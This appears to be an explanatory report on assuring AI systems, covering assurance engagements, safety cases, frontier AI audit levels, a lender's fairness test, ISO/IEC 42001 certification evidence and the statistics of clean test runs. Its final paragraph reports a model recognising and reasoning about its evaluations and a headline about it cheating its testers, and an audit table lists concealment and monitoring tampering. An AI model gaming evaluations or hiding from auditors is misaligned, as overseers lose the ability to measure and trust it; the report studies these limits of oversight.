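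For limited assurance on the X-ray model, the practitioner might interview the testers, recalculate the 92% from the scan-by-scan results and look for odd patterns. For reasonable assurance, they would also have to study the vendor's controls over its testing, such as limits on who can change a scan's label. They would have to confirm that staff use these controls, and asking would not be enough. They might also rerun the model on some of the scans.

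According to the IAASB, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, and materiality is the same for both because it depends on what users need to know. If a practitioner doing limited assurance notices something that suggests a material error, they have to investigate until they can settle the matter. A practitioner also can't switch from reasonable to limited assurance just because they couldn't find enough evidence. The IAASB also says practitioners can't ordinarily put a number on the level of assurance, so "reasonable assurance" doesn't mean 95% confidence.

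A typical report from a testing firm resembles the report from what accountants call an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The practitioner carries out procedures agreed with the client and reports the facts, such as "the model flagged 184 of 200 scans", without drawing a conclusion. The IAASB does not count this as assurance, and it tells practitioners to avoid the words "assurance", "audit" and "review" in such a report where they could mislead readers.

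### Assurance cases

ISAE 3000 requires sufficient evidence but leaves much of the reasoning from that evidence to a conclusion up to the practitioner. Safety engineers set out such reasoning in a document called an assurance case, or a safety case when the claim is about safety. An assurance case starts with a claim about the system, divides it into smaller claims and supports the smallest ones with evidence. It also includes an argument explaining why the evidence supports the smaller claims and why they together establish the main one.

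Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, use the example of a claim that a software test was sound. Their three subclaims also work for the X-ray model:

- **Claim:** the test of the model on 200 scans was sound.
  - **Subclaim:** the labels on the scans were correct. *Evidence:* a biopsy report for each scan.
  - **Subclaim:** the test procedure was sound. *Evidence:* a log showing that the testers ran every scan and counted every result.
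  - **Subclaim:** the tested model is the one the hospital uses. *Evidence:* matching digital fingerprints of the two files.
  - **Side claim:** nothing else could have made the test misleading. *Evidence:* a review of the ways in which such tests go wrong.

Without the side claim, the test could mislead the hospital even if all three subclaims were true. For instance, the vendor might have trained the model on some of the same scans. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step in a finished case to be deductive, meaning that the claim must be true if the subclaims are. Where engineers can't achieve this, they should acknowledge the gap and give it special attention. A list of passed tests also has gaps, but a reader can't see where they are.

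People who build a case for a system tend to notice the evidence in its favour. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want them to search for defeaters, which are reasons why the case might fail. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to support its claim, while a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. In one of their examples, engineers use a tool to judge whether software passed its tests, and they checked the tool thoroughly on the previous version. If the requirements have changed since then, that check may provide no evidence about the new version. Bloomfield and Rushby consider belief in a claim justified only when the engineers have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible remaining doubt would change the conclusion.

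Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021) adapted safety cases to machine learning in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, model training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the engineers produce evidence and fill in a ready-made argument pattern, so they build the safety case alongside the model. For a cancer-screening system, they would first define which types of X-ray machine the system may use, so the vendor would have to consider the hospital's old scanners before training began. They would then set acceptable rates of true and false positives, taking into account how well human experts do and how closely a clinician checks the output.

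AMLAS requires at least one verification activity for each safety requirement, and the developers must not see the verification data. The more critical the model is, the more independent the testers should be. A separate set of data might be enough for a low-risk model, while a critical model might need testers from another organisation. The engineers also have to show that the test platform represents the one in real use, although Hawkins and colleagues don't develop that part of the argument. They leave experts in the field or regulators to set the acceptable level of risk, so the hospital can't use AMLAS to decide whether catching 90% of cancers is enough.

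Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to the most capable AI models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reworks part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks in the style of Bloomfield and Rushby. The expanded argument still had defeaters, which showed that it was incomplete, and a more conventional case might have hidden this. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds that people have to understand a system in its setting before they can understand the case for it. A board therefore gains little by approving a safety case without understanding the system.

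### Assurance levels for frontier AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a system of assurance in which outside auditors would use non-public information to verify the safety and security claims of companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. They would examine each company as a whole, including its computing hardware, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. An auditor who assesses only the flagship product, even correctly, may miss a riskier model that the company has adapted for one customer.

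The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level adds to the access that auditors have at the one below.

| Level | Duration | Access | Evidence | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal information; written statements from the company | The auditors' own tests for dangerous capabilities, limited red teaming, interviews with key staff | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
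| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside key systems; samples of logs and training data; computing and incident records; staff from several departments | Repeats of some of the company's own tests, extensive red teaming, checks that tested and deployed models match | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | A full view of all models and training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | Continuous automated monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
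| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure; inspections at short notice | Verification of the hardware, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January, they considered AAL-1 achievable with existing methods and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready during 2027 if significant investment began soon.

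The names of the levels can mislead anyone who knows ISAE 3000. A sample AAL-1 conclusion reads "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", which is the negative form used for limited assurance. But AAL-1 auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, while an ISAE 3000 practitioner has to judge whether important statements are reasonable. An AAL-1 report might therefore not qualify as limited assurance in the accountants' sense, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields wouldn't call it an audit. AAL-4 goes further than ISAE 3000, which lets a practitioner accept documents as genuine unless there is reason to doubt them. AAL-4 auditors assume that the company may be trying to deceive them.

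The levels grade how thoroughly auditors investigate, but a high level is of limited use if the criteria are weak. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a company against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice, and to be free to define their own metrics. That would stop a company from picking only tests it can pass. However, two auditors could then define different metrics and reach different conclusions about the same company.

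### A lender's audit plan

A technical audit plan lists the tests an organisation will run on an AI system, with their data, metrics and schedule. A plan can cover every phase from data checks to monitoring and still fall short of the rules for assurance. Suppose a lender builds a model that approves or rejects personal loan applications. For its fairness test, an analyst runs the model on 200 applications from women and 200 from men, then divides the women's approval rate by the men's. The model passes if the ratio is at least 0.8. The analyst posts the result on an internal dashboard and works for the head of data science, whose team built the model and chose the threshold.

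The model approves 72 of the 200 men (36%) and 60 of the 200 women (30%). The ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.36, or 0.83, so the dashboard shows a pass. The lender now wants its board, and a bank that funds its loans, to rely on this result.

The plan lacks the independent practitioner that ISAE 3000 requires. The analyst reports to the person who built the model and who would have to explain a failure. The plan also doesn't name any intended users, so nobody has asked the board or the bank what they need to know. The lender could make the result more useful to the board by moving the analyst to a risk department that reports to it. To satisfy the bank, the lender should engage an outside practitioner. The practitioner could still use the analyst's results after checking the analyst's competence and objectivity, but would take sole responsibility for the conclusion. People disagree about whether a firm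 that the lender pays is independent enough.

The subject of the test is also unclear, because the plan doesn't state which population the applications come from. If the analyst took the latest 400 online applications, the result may not hold for people who apply through a broker. The lender should define the population, for example as all complete personal loan applications from January to June 2026, and the analyst should sample from it at random.

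The plan also doesn't tie the tested model to the one in use. The lender may have switched to version 4 in July after the analyst tested version 3 in June. Even if the version is the same, someone may have raised the minimum score for approval or added a rule that rejects people who recently changed jobs. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and it can make an audit result out of date. To detect such changes, the lender should record a digital fingerprint of the model and its settings at the time of the test and compare it regularly with the live system. If they no longer match, the analyst should repeat the test.

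The threshold of 0.8 has a respectable origin. US agencies use four-fifths as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination in hiring, but that doesn't make it suitable for lending. The lender's criterion has trouble with all five of the accountants' tests:

- **Relevance:** the bank may want to know whether women and men who are equally likely to repay have the same chance of a loan. The ratio can't show this because it ignores repayment.
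- **Completeness:** a lender that approved women and men equally often but charged women more interest would pass.
- **Reliability:** the plan doesn't define approval. One analyst might count an offer of half the requested amount as an approval, while another might not.
- **Neutrality:** the team that built the model chose both the metric and the threshold, and may have seen some results first.
- **Understandability:** a board member who sees "pass" may think the lender has shown that the model doesn't discriminate.

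The board and the bank can fix this by agreeing on the metrics, definitions and thresholds before anyone sees the results, and by having the report state them. They might keep the 0.8 threshold and add a comparison of interest rates, or of approval rates among people with similar repayment records. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped select the criteria.

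Even if everyone accepts the 0.8 threshold, the evidence is weak. Statisticians usually calculate a confidence interval for a ratio of two rates from its logarithm. The standard error of the logarithm is √(0.64/72 + 0.70/60), or 0.143. The logarithm of 0.833 is −0.182, and going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −0.463 and 0.099. Converted back to ratios, the 95% interval runs from about 0.63 to 1.10. The result is compatible with a model that approves women less than two-thirds as often as men, or one that slightly favours women.

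Bloomfield and Rushby want evidence that can distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure they describe compares the probability of seeing the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with its probability if *c* is false:

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] ÷ [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)]

The measure is close to 0 for weak evidence and close to 1 for strong evidence. Suppose the lender approves 36% of all men. If the true ratio is 0.90, the model passes the analyst's test about 80% of the time. If the true ratio is 0.75, the model should fail, but it still passes about 34% of the time. The measure is then (0.80 − 0.34) ÷ (0.80 + 0.34), or about 0.4. With 2,000 people in each group, the model would pass over 99% of the time at a ratio of 0.90 and about 9% of the time at 0.75, and the measure would rise to 0.84. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgments to numbers like these,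 but a random sample makes the numbers easy to calculate.

A larger sample would fix this. If the approval rates stayed at 36% and 30%, the lender would need about 9,500 applications in each group to raise the lower end of the interval to 0.8, and a small lender may not have that many. Whether the interval matters also depends on the population, which is unstated. If the 400 applications were all that the lender received in those months, 0.83 is the exact ratio for that period, and the interval matters only for conclusions about later applicants.

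The plan has no rule for deciding which errors are material. Suppose the practitioner finds that the analyst recorded three rejected women as approved. Correcting just those three errors in 400 applications reduces the women's approvals from 60 to 57 and the ratio to 0.79, so the model fails. Before the test, the lender and the users should agree that any error or combination of errors that could move the ratio across the threshold is material. They might also count any deliberate change to the records as material, however small.

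Finally, nobody signs a conclusion, so nobody is accountable for the word "pass" on the dashboard. A written report would fix this, but the practitioner would have to decide what the evidence supports. They could hardly give a positive opinion that the true ratio is at least 0.8 when the interval extends down to 0.63, and the shortage of evidence wouldn't justify switching to limited assurance. They could probably give reasonable assurance on the narrower statement that version 3 approved 36% of the men and 30% of the women in a specified set of 400 applications. The bank could rely on that statement, although it would learn less from it than it seemed to learn from "pass".

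### The testers' reply

Many engineers would object that these repairs turn an afternoon's test into weeks of work. Even Bloomfield and Rushby, who support formal assurance, acknowledge that traditional assurance is often costly and time-consuming, and that people see it as slowing innovation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for just one machine-learning component, which detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake, yet the AMLAS process behind it produces 34 items of safety evidence.

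A four-month audit also can't keep up with a lender that retrains its model every month. Brundage and colleagues accept that some audit conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a conclusion holds, withdraw it automatically when those conditions change, and monitor the system between audits. Testers could fairly answer that automated monitoring is just more testing. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest starting the assurance case at the design stage and reusing standard arguments from earlier cases. This would probably save a firm time on later models, but not on its first.

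The lack of agreed criteria is harder to overcome. Verma and colleagues observe that AI auditors lack the established tools, metrics and processes that financial auditors have, and that even dataset quality has no standard metrics. The COMPAS dispute showed that two reasonable fairness criteria can be impossible to meet together. A signed conclusion based on a badly chosen criterion could do more harm than an unsigned test result, because more people would trust the signed conclusion.

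Under ISAE 3000, however, a practitioner can use criteria designed for a single engagement, even if the industry hasn't agreed on them, provided that they pass the five tests and don't mislead the report's users. The hospital's 90% rule could qualify, and so could a set of ratios that the bank and the lender agree on. But a second bank with different concerns would learn little from the first bank's report. Reliability is also hard to achieve when the result depends on the tester's skill, since two red teams with the same instructions may find different weaknesses. Formal assurance is therefore already practical for a narrow statement about a particular model version and set of data, but much less so for a claim that a model is safe or fair.

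For users who can't wait or can't pay, agreed-upon procedures may be the best compromise. The bank and the lender would choose the tests together, and an outside tester would run them and report the counts without a conclusion. This would suit a bank with its own statisticians, but a loan applicant reading the same report would have to work out what a ratio of 0.83 means.

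## Does a well-run management system produce safer AI systems?

Suppose 200 vendors sell X-ray models and half of them hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. If good management makes AI safer, the certified vendors' models should miss fewer cancers, or those vendors should notice and correct the misses sooner, so that fewer patients are harmed. If a management system mainly produces records, knowing which vendors are certified would not help a hospital predict whose model will fail. Or certification may help only the vendors that follow the standard between audits, in which case the average difference between the two groups would be small.

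Nobody has yet made this comparison for AI, though researchers have looked closely at what a verdict of conformity leaves out.

### CEDAR-42001 and an invented robot fleet

In June 2026, Surve and colleagues published CEDAR-42001, a method for ISO/IEC 42001 audits that grades an organisation's practices as well as checking whether they conform. It splits Clauses 4 to 10 of the standard into 159 audit questions, each covering one requirement. For each question, an assessor decides whether the organisation conforms, then scores the practice behind the answer from 0 to 4 on five scales: whether records link it to responsible people and decisions, whether staff carry it out consistently, whether anyone monitors it, whether faults lead to improvements, and whether the teams it affects coordinate. An answer reaches the "High-assurance" category if its scores for monitoring, improvement and coordination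 average at least 2.5.

To try the method, Surve and colleagues invented a company called Meridian Robotics, which builds and runs a fleet of mobile robots, and wrote its policies, risk records and procedures. They gave Meridian good conventional safety engineering, including an independent emergency stop, but weaker control of its AI. Nobody at Meridian monitors how well the models perform in use. The scope of its AIMS excludes the network that carries stop commands, and its Statement of Applicability lists some controls as implemented although there is no record of anyone operating them.

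Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions, or 89.9%, but only 49 of those 143 answers (34.3%) reached High assurance. For example, a release checklist that staff always follow could conform and still score low if nobody has ever checked whether it stops bad releases. Surve and colleagues had chosen the cut-off themselves, so they recalculated the share in four other ways. Raising the cut-off to 2.75 reduced the share to 22.4%, and averaging all five scales raised it to 46.2%.

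Meridian would not get a certificate as it stands, because seven of the other 16 findings were major nonconformities. Correcting those seven would not change the 94 answers that conformed but fell below High assurance, and a certifier would have no grounds to object to them. Most of the 159 answers concerned the company as a whole. Only 32 concerned a specific part of the robots or their supervision, and those on sensing averaged 0.8 out of 4 for monitoring.

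These percentages depend on what Surve and colleagues wrote into Meridian's files. If they had invented a company that monitors its models closely, the 34.3% would have been higher, so it can't be an estimate of how often real certified companies have this gap. The invented case shows only that a company can satisfy an auditor on a requirement while having little evidence that the practice works. It can't connect low scores with accidents, because Meridian's robots don't exist and a low score means thin evidence, not a failed control. One analyst derived all 159 questions, and nobody has tested whether two assessors would score the same company alike.

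### The Cruise accident

Surve and colleagues also applied the method to a real accident. In October 2023 in San Francisco, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi stopped after the collision. While the pedestrian was still underneath, the taxi began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over.

The researchers identify four weaknesses. The car's perception system lost track of the pedestrian's position. Its control software chose to pull over when it should have stayed still. Remote staff could not step in before the manoeuvre ended. Investigators also found faults in how the company communicated and reported the incident. Although the car's movement caused the harm, an engineer who examined only the brakes and steering would have missed all four weaknesses.

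Surve and colleagues were able to answer 51 of the 159 questions from public records, and 50 of the answers were nonconformities. That ratio may partly reflect the method, because investigators write about what went wrong and seldom list the procedures that worked, and the researchers knew the outcome when they coded the answers. ISO and IEC published the standard two months after the accident, so Cruise could not have held a certificate at the time. The accident is therefore no evidence that certification fails or that it would have helped.

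It does suggest which faults a management system could plausibly prevent. No test of the car would have revealed that the company would report an accident badly, but an auditor could have examined its reporting procedure beforehand. The pullover would have been harder to prevent, because an auditor sampling release records might have found every test signed off if nobody had thought to test the car with a person underneath it. A good risk assessment could have raised that possibility, but ISO/IEC 42001 can't guarantee that anyone will think of it.

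### The missing study of ISO/IEC 42001

No published study appears to compare AI failures at companies with and without ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The closest is an opinion survey, *Assessment of the Benefits of the ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management System* (Mazzinghy, Silva and colleagues, 2025), which asked 44 people working in Brazilian logistics to rate 15 possible benefits of the standard from 0 to 10. Respondents with more than 20 years' experience received half of the total weight. Customer satisfaction, operational efficiency, innovation and company image ranked highest.

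The survey measured what logistics professionals consider important, not what happened after anyone adopted the standard. But *CORTEX* (2025), a paper proposing a way to score AI risks, cites it as reporting operational benefits "following ISO 42001 implementation". This wording misleadingly suggests that the benefits were measured.

BSI, which sells certification, interviewed 16 people at organisations that had adopted ISO/IEC 42001 early. According to Adams's *Lessons from businesses adopting the world's first AI Management System standard*, they said the standard helped them reassure customers and find uses of AI they might otherwise have overlooked. Finding those uses could plausibly make AI safer, since a hospital can't manage the risks of a model it doesn't know its staff are using. But nobody counted the overlooked systems the interviewees found or checked whether any were dangerous.

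A proper study would be difficult because the standard is only three years old and some certified companies may have no history of failures to examine. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* advises that a new firm may be able to seek certification before it is fully operational, provided its procedures and policies are in place.

Another obstacle is the number of vendors a study would need. If 5% of vendors had a serious AI failure each year and certification reduced that to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 certified vendors and as many uncertified ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a year's data. They would need fewer vendors if they counted missed cancers instead of failed vendors, but hospitals would first have to count the misses in the same way.

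### Self-selection

Even with plenty of data, a simple comparison of certified and uncertified vendors could mislead, because vendors choose whether to seek a certificate. Suppose half of all vendors are careful and have two failures a year each, while the other half are careless and have six. Certification has no effect on failures, but 80% of the careful vendors get a certificate and only 20% of the careless ones do. The certified vendors then average 2.8 failures and the others 5.2, so certification appears to cut failures by 46%.

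The bias can also make certification look less effective than it is. If buyers demand certificates mainly for dangerous uses, certified vendors may have more failures than uncertified ones even if the standard makes their systems safer.

Self-selection is less of a problem for a hospital choosing between vendors. If careful vendors are the ones that seek certificates, a certificate helps the hospital find them, even if certification did not make them careful. Self-selection matters much more to a vendor that hopes certification will make its model safer, or to a government that wants to make certification compulsory. If it were compulsory, careless vendors would get certificates too, and the hospital could no longer use them to identify the careful ones.

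Researchers commonly deal with this problem by matching each certified company with an uncertified one of similar size, industry and record. They can also compare how the two groups change over time, a method called difference-in-differences. If certified factories go from ten injuries a year to seven while similar uncertified ones go from ten to nine, the estimated effect is two fewer injuries a year. Neither method fully accounts for cases where a new chief executive decides to take safety seriously, retrains the staff and applies for a certificate as part of the same effort.

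### Quality and workplace safety

ISO 9001, the quality management standard, has the longest record. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business than similar companies that didn't. Among the survivors, the adopters' sales, employment and pay also grew faster. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so a large fall in injuries would have been surprising. Even with matching, better-run companies may have been more likely to adopt it.

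A much larger British study, *The economic value of accredited management systems certification* (Li, Moffat and Kneller, 2026), found less benefit. It linked certificates to the accounts of 34,583 UK firms with ISO 9001. The certified firms had higher revenue and productivity than others, but the change soon after a first certificate was small and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Li and colleagues attribute much of the gap to stronger firms choosing certification. The modest finding is easier to believe because the study's publisher, UKAS, accredits certifiers and would benefit from a better result.

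Li and colleagues defend certification on two grounds. Firms usually spend 12 to 24 months preparing for a certificate, so some of the benefit may come before certification and not be measured. Firms that were already certified also maintained their revenue better during Brexit and the pandemic, with small and medium-sized firms benefiting most. But revenue is a poor guide to safety, because a vendor's sales of a cancer-detection model can rise even if the model misses more cancers.

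Workplace safety is a closer comparison, because researchers can count the harm that the standard is meant to prevent. OHSAS 18001 was the main international standard for occupational health and safety before ISO 45001 replaced it. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification data from 1995 to 2016 with official US injury records. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. After matching workplaces and comparing changes over time, the study estimated that certification itself reduced cases by a further 20%, and reduced cases serious enough to involve a job transfer or work restrictions by 24%.

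This is probably the best evidence for the process side of the argument, but workplaces that were about to improve anyway may have been more likely to seek certification, and matching can't entirely rule that out. BSI, which published OHSAS 18001, therefore overstates the evidence when it says the same team's research, on roughly 300 certified establishments, can "conclusively prove" that such a standard benefits an organisation.

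Spanish data point to a weaker effect. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,898 certified firms with 3,249 others. The certified firms reported 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and the others 62, but the difference was not statistically significant. It became significant once the researchers allowed for industry and size, although all these factors together explained less than 5% of the variation between firms. Certified firms also reported more fatal accidents, about 0.59 per 1,000 employees against 0.05, but fatal accidents are so rare that a few can change these rates a lot.

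Selection into certification ran in the opposite direction in Spain from the United States. Across 51 Spanish industries, certification was more common where minor and serious accidents were more frequent, with correlations of about 0.6. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suggest that firms in dangerous industries seek certificates because they face pressure to look responsible. The Spanish survey covered a single two-year period, so it can't show whether a firm improved after certification. The American study deserves more weight on that question because it can show changes after certification.

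### Pollution and symbolic adoption

Like ISO/IEC 42001, the environmental management standard ISO 14001 lets organisations set their own performance targets. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities regulated as major pollution sources under the Clean Air Act and found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. The result held after they accounted for each facility's past emissions and compliance, and for the possibility that cleaner facilities choose to join. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, they analysed about 3,700 facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations.

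A standard without performance thresholds can therefore be associated with better performance. This weakens the objection that ISO/IEC 42001 can't affect safety because it sets no maximum error rate. A facility that has to measure its emissions and set its own target may still reduce them.

However, *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found no significant difference in environmental performance between certified and uncertified facilities overall. Certified facilities that had implemented ISO 14001 well outperformed comparable uncertified ones, while those that had implemented it badly did no better than facilities without a certificate. A buyer who saw only the certificates could not have told the two groups apart. Facilities also choose how much effort to put into implementation, so the careful implementers may have been better managed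 from the start.

Management researchers call it symbolic adoption when a company gets a certificate for its reputation and changes little in its daily work. Motives for certification vary enough to make this likely in some cases. In a 2012 survey by the International Accreditation Forum, which Li and colleagues cite, 47% of respondents wanted to improve their internal operations, 32% had customers who required a certificate and 13% wanted to satisfy regulations. A customer's requirement gives even an indifferent company a reason to apply, though companies with such customers may still take the standard seriously.

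A vendor that needs a certificate for a hospital tender could write a good testing procedure, follow it for the releases before the audit and then stop. Whether auditors would notice depends partly on their incentives. The CEDAR-42001 scales for monitoring and improvement are meant to grade how well a company carries out a requirement, which Aravind and Christmann found to matter. Nobody has yet checked whether companies with higher scores later have fewer failures.

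### Information security

Studies of ISO/IEC 27001, which seems the closest comparison because it also covers software, mostly measure something other than security incidents. Mirtsch et al. (2021) asked 125 respondents why they adopted the standard, what effects they had experienced and what obstacles they met. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examines 111 certification announcements and finds that share prices rose more than expected. Investors may have expected fewer breaches, or just more customers. Neither study can establish whether certified companies suffered fewer attacks, and both leave out companies that never sought the certificate.

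PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015* presents the absence of certified companies as a reason to get certified. PECB is in the certification and training business. If few companies were certified, this absence would be likely even if certification had no effect. For example, if only 1% of the companies at risk of a large breach had certificates, the chance that ten breached companies would include no certified one would be 0.99^10, or about 90%.

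Incident counts can also mislead, because a company with good monitoring detects breaches that a careless company never notices. Certification could therefore raise the number of known incidents while reducing the actual number. A study of AI would have the same problem. A vendor that follows up patients whose scans its model cleared will find more missed cancers than a vendor that doesn't, and its public record will look worse.

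### Applying this to AI

The older studies support a modest expectation that a management system can reduce failures at companies that use it, and the American injury data suggest that the reduction can be worthwhile. The 20% figure can't simply be transferred to AI. Factories know many of the causes of injuries and how to address them, such as by guarding a machine, marking a walkway or shortening a shift. An AI vendor may record a failure promptly, trace it to the model and still not know how to retrain the model without causing a new fault.

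Feedback on AI systems is also slower. An injured worker usually knows about the injury that day, while a patient whose cancer the model missed may not find out for two years. By then the vendor may have replaced the model several times. A factory owner also controls most of the workplace, whereas the vendor doesn't run the hospital where the harm happens, and the harm may come through another supplier's language model.

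However, a vendor that ships an untested version, ignores complaints or forgets to tell hospitals about a known fault is making the kind of mistake that management systems have addressed for decades. Certification should help most with these mistakes. There is less reason to expect it to prevent failures that none of the vendor's staff could have anticipated, and the older studies don't measure how common such failures are in AI.

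### The certifiers' reply

Certifiers can answer that nobody promised what their critics are testing. According to ANAB's *Expected Outcomes of Accredited Certification*, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and ISO issued joint statements in July 2009 on what buyers should expect from ISO 9001 and ISO 14001. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* says that a certificate doesn't mean the product is superior or that every item will meet its specification.

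IAF and ISO's 2022 *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000* similarly says that a certified food company may still have to recall its products, and that certification doesn't establish that it complies fully with the law. BSI also tells companies that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't guarantee compliance with any single regulation.

The reply is fair about individual failures. One bad model from a certified vendor doesn't refute the standard, just as PECB's list of breaches doesn't confirm it. But the 2009 statement covers products as well as procedures, describing an organisation that "consistently provides products that meet customer and applicable statutory and regulatory requirements". The food-safety statement likewise presents certification as assuring customers that "the food is safe". Both are claims about average results, so researchers can reasonably test them by comparing certified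 companies with others.

Sales material goes further. SGS's *ISO/IEC 42001 certification* says that certification enables a client to implement AI "safely, with evidence of responsibility and accountability". To support the word "safely", SGS would need data comparable to the injury data that Viswanathan and colleagues had, and nobody has collected such data for AI.

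## How much can testing establish?

Suppose the hospital's language model drafts 1,000 radiology reports in a trial, and none contains another patient's data. The vendor asks an outside firm to sign a conclusion that the model doesn't leak patient data. The firm still has to work out how often a model that passes this trial could leak patient data.

### What a clean run proves

Let *p* be the model's true failure rate, the share of all reports in which it would leak something. Each test is clean with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the probabilities for the next, the probability that *n* tests are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

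A model that leaks in 1% of reports would almost never pass all 1,000 tests, since 0.99^1000 is about 0.004%. A model that leaks in 0.1% of reports would pass about 37% of the time, so the firm can't rule that rate out even if the model passes.

Statisticians usually set the upper bound on the failure rate, *p*, at the value where the chance of a clean run is 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* clean tests, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

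For 1,000 clean tests the limit is 0.3%, which would allow up to 3,000 leaks in a million reports. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the vendor would need about three million clean tests. One failure would raise the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the vendor would need about 4.7 million tests in total, with no second failure.

A model also has to be far better than the target to have a fair chance of passing. One that fails once in a million uses on average would complete three million tests without a failure only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a model would need a true failure rate of about one in 28 million.

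### The limit for very rare failures

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models. Two 1993 papers, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined targets such as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that rate takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

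Littlewood and Strigini also found that an engineer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees 1,000 hours without a failure should give only about even odds on another 1,000 failure-free hours. Butler and Finelli considered a popular way round the limit, which is to have separate teams write versions of a program and combine their outputs by voting. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But confirming that the failures are independent takes about as much testing as the original claim needed.

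Running many tests is easier for AI than for flight software, which has to run in real time, because a vendor can send prompts to many copies of a model at once. The vendor then needs a way to judge three million answers. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one good report in 10,000, people have 300 false alarms to sort through. If it also misses a fifth of the leaks, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*. A well-funded vendor could manage both problems, but it would have more trouble with the assumptions behind the formula.

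### Where AI strains the assumptions

Independence is easy to lose. A tester who needs 1,000 prompts may write 50 and have a language model reword each of them 20 times. If all the rewordings of a prompt pass or fail together, the tester has effectively run only 50 tests, and the limit is about 6% instead of 0.3%.

The formula also assumes that the test inputs come from the same mix as the inputs in real use. Suppose 5% of the hospital's referral letters are handwritten, the model leaks data in 10% of the reports it drafts from them, and the test set contains only typed letters. The model can pass every test while leaking in 0.5% of all reports, which is above the limit the firm calculated. Similarly, Srivastava and colleagues warn that a red team's attack success rate for a banking chatbot can mislead if the prompts have nothing to do with banking.

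An attacker can change the mix of inputs a model receives, so testers have no fixed mix to sample from. Suppose one ordinary letter in ten million contains wording that makes the model reveal a patient's record. Three million random tests would miss that wording about 74% of the time. An attacker who found it could send it in every letter, and the vendor's measured failure rate would no longer predict how often the model reveals records at the hospital.

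The count of clean tests restarts with each new version of the model. If a vendor releases twelve versions in a year and each passes 1,000 tests, the 12,000 clean tests support a limit of 0.025% on the average failure rate of the twelve versions. Any one of them could still have a rate of 0.3%. The 0.025% limit doesn't apply to a thirteenth version unless the vendor can show that the changes don't affect the failure rate.

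Finally, some models can recognise a test. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, observed in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that another tester, Apollo Research, found the model far less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to say it was being tested. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may mention them less.

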